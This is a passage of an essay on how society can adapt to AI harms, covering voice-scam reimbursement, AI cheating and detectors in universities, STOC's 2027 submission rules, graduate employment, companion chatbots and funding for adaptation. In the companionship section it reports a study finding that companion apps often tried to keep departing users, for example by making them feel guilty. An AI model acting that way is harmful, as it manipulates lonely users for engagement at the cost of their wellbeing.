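It makes more sense to rely on measures that work even if the victim believes the lie. A family can agree to hang up and call back on a known number before sending money. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to reimburse most victims who are tricked into making a transfer, up to £85,000, with the sender's and recipient's banks splitting the cost. In the first nine months, banks returned almost nine-tenths of the money lost in cases the rule covered. The rule applies whether or not the fraudster used AI, so nobody has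 to prove that AI was involved.

### Schools and scholarship

An essay used to be decent evidence of learning because it was hard to write one without learning something. In *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*, Freeman reports that 88% of British undergraduates had used AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. The 88% includes harmless uses, such as asking for an explanation.

Markers often fail to detect exam answers written by a language model. Researchers at the University of Reading submitted answers written by GPT-4 to online psychology exams under the names of 33 invented students. The markers, who did not know about the test, failed to flag 94% of the submissions and gave them higher average grades than real students' work (Scarfe and colleagues, *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). Current models write far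 better than GPT-4.

Damage to learning is a separate problem from cheating. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial of chatbots for mathematics practice among nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without chatbots. Another group, whose chatbot was instructed to give hints instead of answers, did even better in practice and largely avoided the loss on the exam. The trial is good evidence for this defence, which costs the school little. But a student who prefers answers can open another chatbot at home, and the university trial of AI tutors showed that access alone can lower grades.

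Many schools first turned to software that detects machine-written text. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023, after reporting that it caught only 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on English exam essays by non-native speakers and found that, on average, they wrongly flagged 61% of the essays. Non-native speakers tend to use simpler and more predictable words, which the detectors treated as a sign of machine writing.

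The best detectors have since improved a lot. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that one commercial product made almost no mistakes on longer passages. Even so, a university that checks 160,000 honest essays a year with a false alarm rate of 0.5% will wrongly flag 800 of them. Unlike a plagiarism checker, which can show the copied source, a detector gives only a score, which an innocent student has no way to rebut. A university can reasonably use the score to start a conversation with the student, but it is poor grounds for punishment.

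Universities can redesign assessment so that they don't need to detect AI use. The University of Sydney, for example, divides assessment into supervised tests, which establish what students can do themselves, and open assignments in which they may use AI. Oral exams also establish what students can do themselves, but examining 300 students for 20 minutes each takes 100 hours. Dropping essays altogether would also remove a good way of learning to think through a long argument. The evidence that these designs restore learning is weaker than the evidence that detectors fail.

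Researchers now have a similar problem with one another's papers. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science. Its *Explaining the New Policies* notes that AI makes it much easier for authors to produce papers that solve important open problems they don't understand. Such a paper may be correct, but the committee worries that its authors could not explain the result or answer basic questions about it, which would defeat much of the purpose of a conference.

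STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, had risen by 50% and 66%, while ICLR, a large machine learning conference, had gone from 20,000 to 60,000 in a single year. The 99 members of STOC's committee therefore adopted a set of experimental rules for 2027:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors give their names and post their papers publicly.
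- Each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a human author, visible on screen, explains the work.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI, and authors must disclose any substantial use.

The video requirement is the most interesting rule because it tests authors' understanding instead of trying to detect AI. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The rule also slows submission, which matters because AI has cut the work of writing a paper far more than the work of judging one.

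STOC lists 1,665 submissions under the new rules. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, and perhaps many more without the rules. If each paper needs three reviews, each committee member is responsible for about 50 reviews, up from 24, though members can ask outside experts for help. Watching every video once would take each member another seven hours. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the rules, so the total doesn't show that they failed. Whether the rules improved the selection will become clearer after the committee announces its decisions in February 2027.

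The rules may also create new unfairness. A nervous speaker or one with weak English may give a poor talk about an excellent proof. Naming the authors can also bias reviewers. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin randomly assigned reviewers at another computer science conference to see authors' names or not, and those who saw them favoured famous authors and leading universities (*Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, 2017). *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026) proposes a different reform, sorting submissions into tracks. Feige also expects AI to make reviewing faster and better. If it does, the imbalance between writing and judging could shrink without strict limits on authors.

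### Work

AI can reduce employment without anyone losing a job. If experienced staff can use a language model to do a junior colleague's routine work, the company may stop advertising the junior post. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 2005–19 trend predicts. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to hires that employers never made, not to layoffs.

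It is much less certain that AI caused this. The researchers point to higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The long-run trend is also a weak baseline, because white-collar employment would not necessarily have kept growing at its old pace without AI.

Comparisons between occupations remove some of these problems, since interest rates affect all occupations to some degree. The best-known comparison is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford. According to *No-Regrets Bets* (Fain, 2026), the study's August 2026 update found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed jobs. A year earlier the gap was 13%.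 The study could not establish that AI was responsible, because software companies, for instance, are highly exposed to AI but also hired heavily during the pandemic. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) describes data indicating that AI is to blame for a job market as bad as in a major recession for some recent graduates, especially in computer science.

Other researchers have found little effect of AI on employment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined American unemployment in June, July and August 2026. The rate for recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but the increase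 over time was still not significant. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment. In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect on the American labour market, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*.

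These results can all be true. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 graduates used to start in highly exposed jobs, and employers now offer 19% fewer of those jobs, or 243. If 50 of the 57 graduates who miss out find other work, unemployment rises by only 0.7 percentage points, which a survey could easily miss, but those 50 may still earn less for years. Both sides also have an interest in the answer, since Anthropic sells the technology and RAISE US exists to help workers adapt to it.

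Governments can help before they settle the cause, but they need to know what kind of shortage they face. Fain describes a paper by the policy researcher Rachel Lipson, who asks whether young people lack the right skills, can't find the employers who want them, cost too much for what they can do so far, or face a lack of jobs. Apprenticeships may help if they lack skills, while a wage subsidy makes more sense if they cost too much. If there aren't enough jobs, training mostly changes who gets them.

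*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz et al., 2022) reviews randomised trials of programmes that train low-paid workers for particular industries, and finds that they raised earnings by more than a tenth. But these programmes choose their participants carefully. *The Programs That Work Screen Out Four in Five Applicants* (2026), an article on the machine-run site The Stochastic Parrot, describes an Anthropic review of 56 randomised job-training studies that reached the conclusion in the title. The trials compare people who all passed the screening, so the gains are real, but we learn little from them about the applicants who were screened out. If those admitted earn $5,000 more a year and the rest gain nothing, the average gain per applicant is only $1,000.

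The jobs that a course prepares people for can also disappear. In New York, the fall in entry-level technology hiring has hurt both graduates and people in technology training programmes, according to the Center for an Urban Future's *Strengthening NYC’s Entry-Level Tech Pathways in the Age of AI* (2026).

There is better evidence that income support protects people than that it helps them return to work. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) reports on a trial that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. They worked a little over an hour less a week than people who received $50 a month, and the share with a job or looking for one was two percentage points lower. The drop in work was modest relative to the large increase in security, but the money did not lead recipients to better jobs.

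Wage insurance encourages work more directly. An American programme covered up to half the lost pay when workers aged 50 and over lost jobs to foreign competition and took lower-paid ones. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared workers just above and below the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and the programme seems to have paid for itself.

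Wage insurance does nothing for someone who has never had a job. In the United States, unemployment insurance usually doesn't help either, because it requires previous earnings. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) presents an early-warning system for California based on unemployment insurance claims. The system can detect layoffs, but it will largely miss graduates who were never hired. If employers are cutting jobs mainly by not hiring, much of the existing safety net will not help the people affected.

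That strengthens the case for creating jobs. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, would spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in care, education and public services. Such spending would help even if interest rates are the main cause of the shortfall. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* favors targeted measures that governments can adjust, because it expects AI's effects to be uneven.

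### Companionship

A chatbot is always available, rarely disagrees and has no troubles of its own. That can comfort someone with nobody to talk to, but it may also make other people seem demanding by comparison. Companies that earn more from longer conversations have a reason to encourage this. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. In more than a third of cases, the app tried to keep them, for example by making them feel guilty for leaving.

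In a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so for most of them AI has not replaced human friends altogether.

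The study can't show that AI made anyone lonely, because lonely people may be more likely to use it as a companion. Suppose 20% of young people are lonely, and half of them use AI as a companion, compared with 29% of the others. Then 33% use it this way overall, as in the survey. About 30% of the users are lonely, but only 15% of the non-users, even though AI has had no effect on anyone. AI could even have made the users less lonely than they would otherwise have been. A move to a new town or a bad year at school could also cause both loneliness and AI use.

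Experiments have had mixed results. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, another paper by De Freitas and colleagues, found that talking to a companion app relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least in the short term. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 adults for four weeks and found that those who used the chatbot most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. The study randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and the topics, but not how long people used it, so this finding, like Gallup's, does not show that heavy use caused the harm. Neither experiment can show how years of use affect teenagers.

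Age limits are a blunt measure when the evidence is so uncertain. Character.AI, a popular companion service, stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. This protects teenagers whom the chats would harm, but also deprives others of chats that comfort them. Reliable age checks require users to submit identity documents or a photograph of their face. Teenagers can get round these checks, or switch to a general chatbot or an open-weight model.

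Design rules can reduce the harm from companion services without removing the comfort they give. A California law in force since January 2026 requires these services to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. When a service knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the companion is not human. The reminder is easy to add but probably has little effect, since most users already know they are talking to a machine. A ban on replies that make users feel guilty for leaving might do more, and an inspector could check compliance by ending a few hundred test conversations. Companies could also test such changes on randomly chosen users before governments make them compulsory, provided that they measure loneliness and not just time spent in the app.

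### Measuring a society's ability to cope

Apart from the British bank rule, few of these measures have a wide reach and have been shown in tests to have a large effect. Efforts are uneven and largely untested, as Bengio and colleagues found for resilience to AI in general. Some responses to hacking are fairly mature, but detectors of AI-generated content are not. A measure that works for one language or income group may not work for another.

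They recommend a cycle of forecasting, small trials and evaluation. For jobs, this could begin with monitoring which occupations are at risk, followed by training partnerships and unemployment insurance, retraining, and eventually lifelong education. They also warn that a weakness in one system can undo strength in another. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because staff could not get to work by road or rail. Similarly, a good retraining scheme is of little use if a chatbot could have taken the exams for its certificates.

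*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) sorts indicators of a country's preparedness into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions, such as poverty or reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers what a country can use immediately after a shock, such as emergency services. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies, such as security standards and training. A rich country may have low vulnerability but weak adaptive capacity.

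A trial of the framework on Australia, using public data, identified some gaps, such as medical stockpiles and government cybersecurity. It could not determine whether the country was prepared enough, because nobody has defined "enough". Many of the available figures were international rankings, and a country can rank highly even when every country is badly prepared.

The prototype also covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks. Useful indicators for social harms might include the share of scam losses that victims recover, the share of a degree that is based on supervised work, and how long an unemployed graduate can count on an income. Governments could collect data on all of these now.

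Expert opinion is easier to get than a measurement of people's present resilience, but it is a poor substitute. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* reports a 2026 survey in which 45% of 386 experts expected people to have little or no resilience once AI plays a much larger role in life. These answers are predictions, and people who answer such a survey may be more worried than those who don't. The experts' more useful point is that institutions should carry most of the burden. An individual can't check every voice on the telephone or find out why an algorithm rejected a job application.

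### Who pays for adaptation

Damage control can let the companies that profit from a technology leave the work and expense to everyone else. Teachers rewrite their courses, volunteer reviewers read twice as many papers, and graduates pay for another qualification. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers would bear only part of the harm their products could cause, and so have limited reason to invest in resilience.

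This is a serious objection to unfunded damage control, but it doesn't favour secrecy, because teachers would have had to rewrite their courses even if every company had stopped releasing models this year. It is a better argument for making whoever benefits pay more of the cost, which could be done in several ways.

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to prevent that harm. It suits companion apps fairly well, because the company chose the design and the victim is identifiable. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with a lawsuit against Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide, and California's law lets injured users sue. But the strength of the incentive depends on the victims' chance of winning. A company facing full liability would drop a feature that earns it $20 million and does $30 million of harm, but it would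 keep the feature if victims could prove only a tenth of the harm in court, because it would then pay only $3 million.

Liability hardly works for lost jobs, because a graduate can't identify the employer who would have hired them, and an employer who decides not to recruit has broken no law. Taxes are more practical. Some of the experts in the Imagining the Digital Future survey want to change the tax system to make replacing people less attractive, and RAISE US is exploring changes to corporate taxes, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). Bernardi and colleagues point out that compensation for a lost job could exceed the lost income.

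A general tax on AI would raise money without anyone having to prove who harmed whom. But a hospital that uses a model to write up notes would pay at the same rate as an app that exploits lonely teenagers, and companies would pass some of the tax on to their customers. The tax is therefore a good way to fund adaptation, but a government that also wants to discourage particular harms needs liability or specific rules.

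Companies have also begun to pay voluntarily. RAISE US started with more than $500 million for education and training, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. This is a lot for a new charity, but it comes to only about $330 for each of the 1.5 million missing jobs, and at $10,000 a person it would train 50,000 people. Bengio and colleagues list smaller commitments, including $50 million from OpenAI for AI literacy, community projects and economic opportunity, and $10 million from Anthropic for research on AI's economic effects. Together these come to less than 0.2% of the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation's pledge of $25 billion is far larger, but it covers several causes, and the part on resilience is for technical solutions rather than more teachers.

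Voluntary funding also lets the donor choose which problems to address. An AI company may be willing to fund training, which treats unemployment as a lack of skills, but less willing to fund independent research into whether its product makes people lonely. Taxes would let elected governments make that choice, though they may take years to agree on a tax. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the size of the disruption does not justify delaying help for workers.

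Sometimes it is better for someone other than the developer to pay. When a fraudster uses a cloned voice, British banks can delay the suspicious transfer whichever program made the voice, even an open-weight model whose developer is out of reach. Making banks bear the loss gives them a reason to delay such transfers. Universities are better placed than OpenAI to redesign an exam, but they have no comparable profits to pay for the extra work. If nobody funds it, teachers work evenings and classes get larger. No public budget records this, so damage control seems to take fewer resources than it does.
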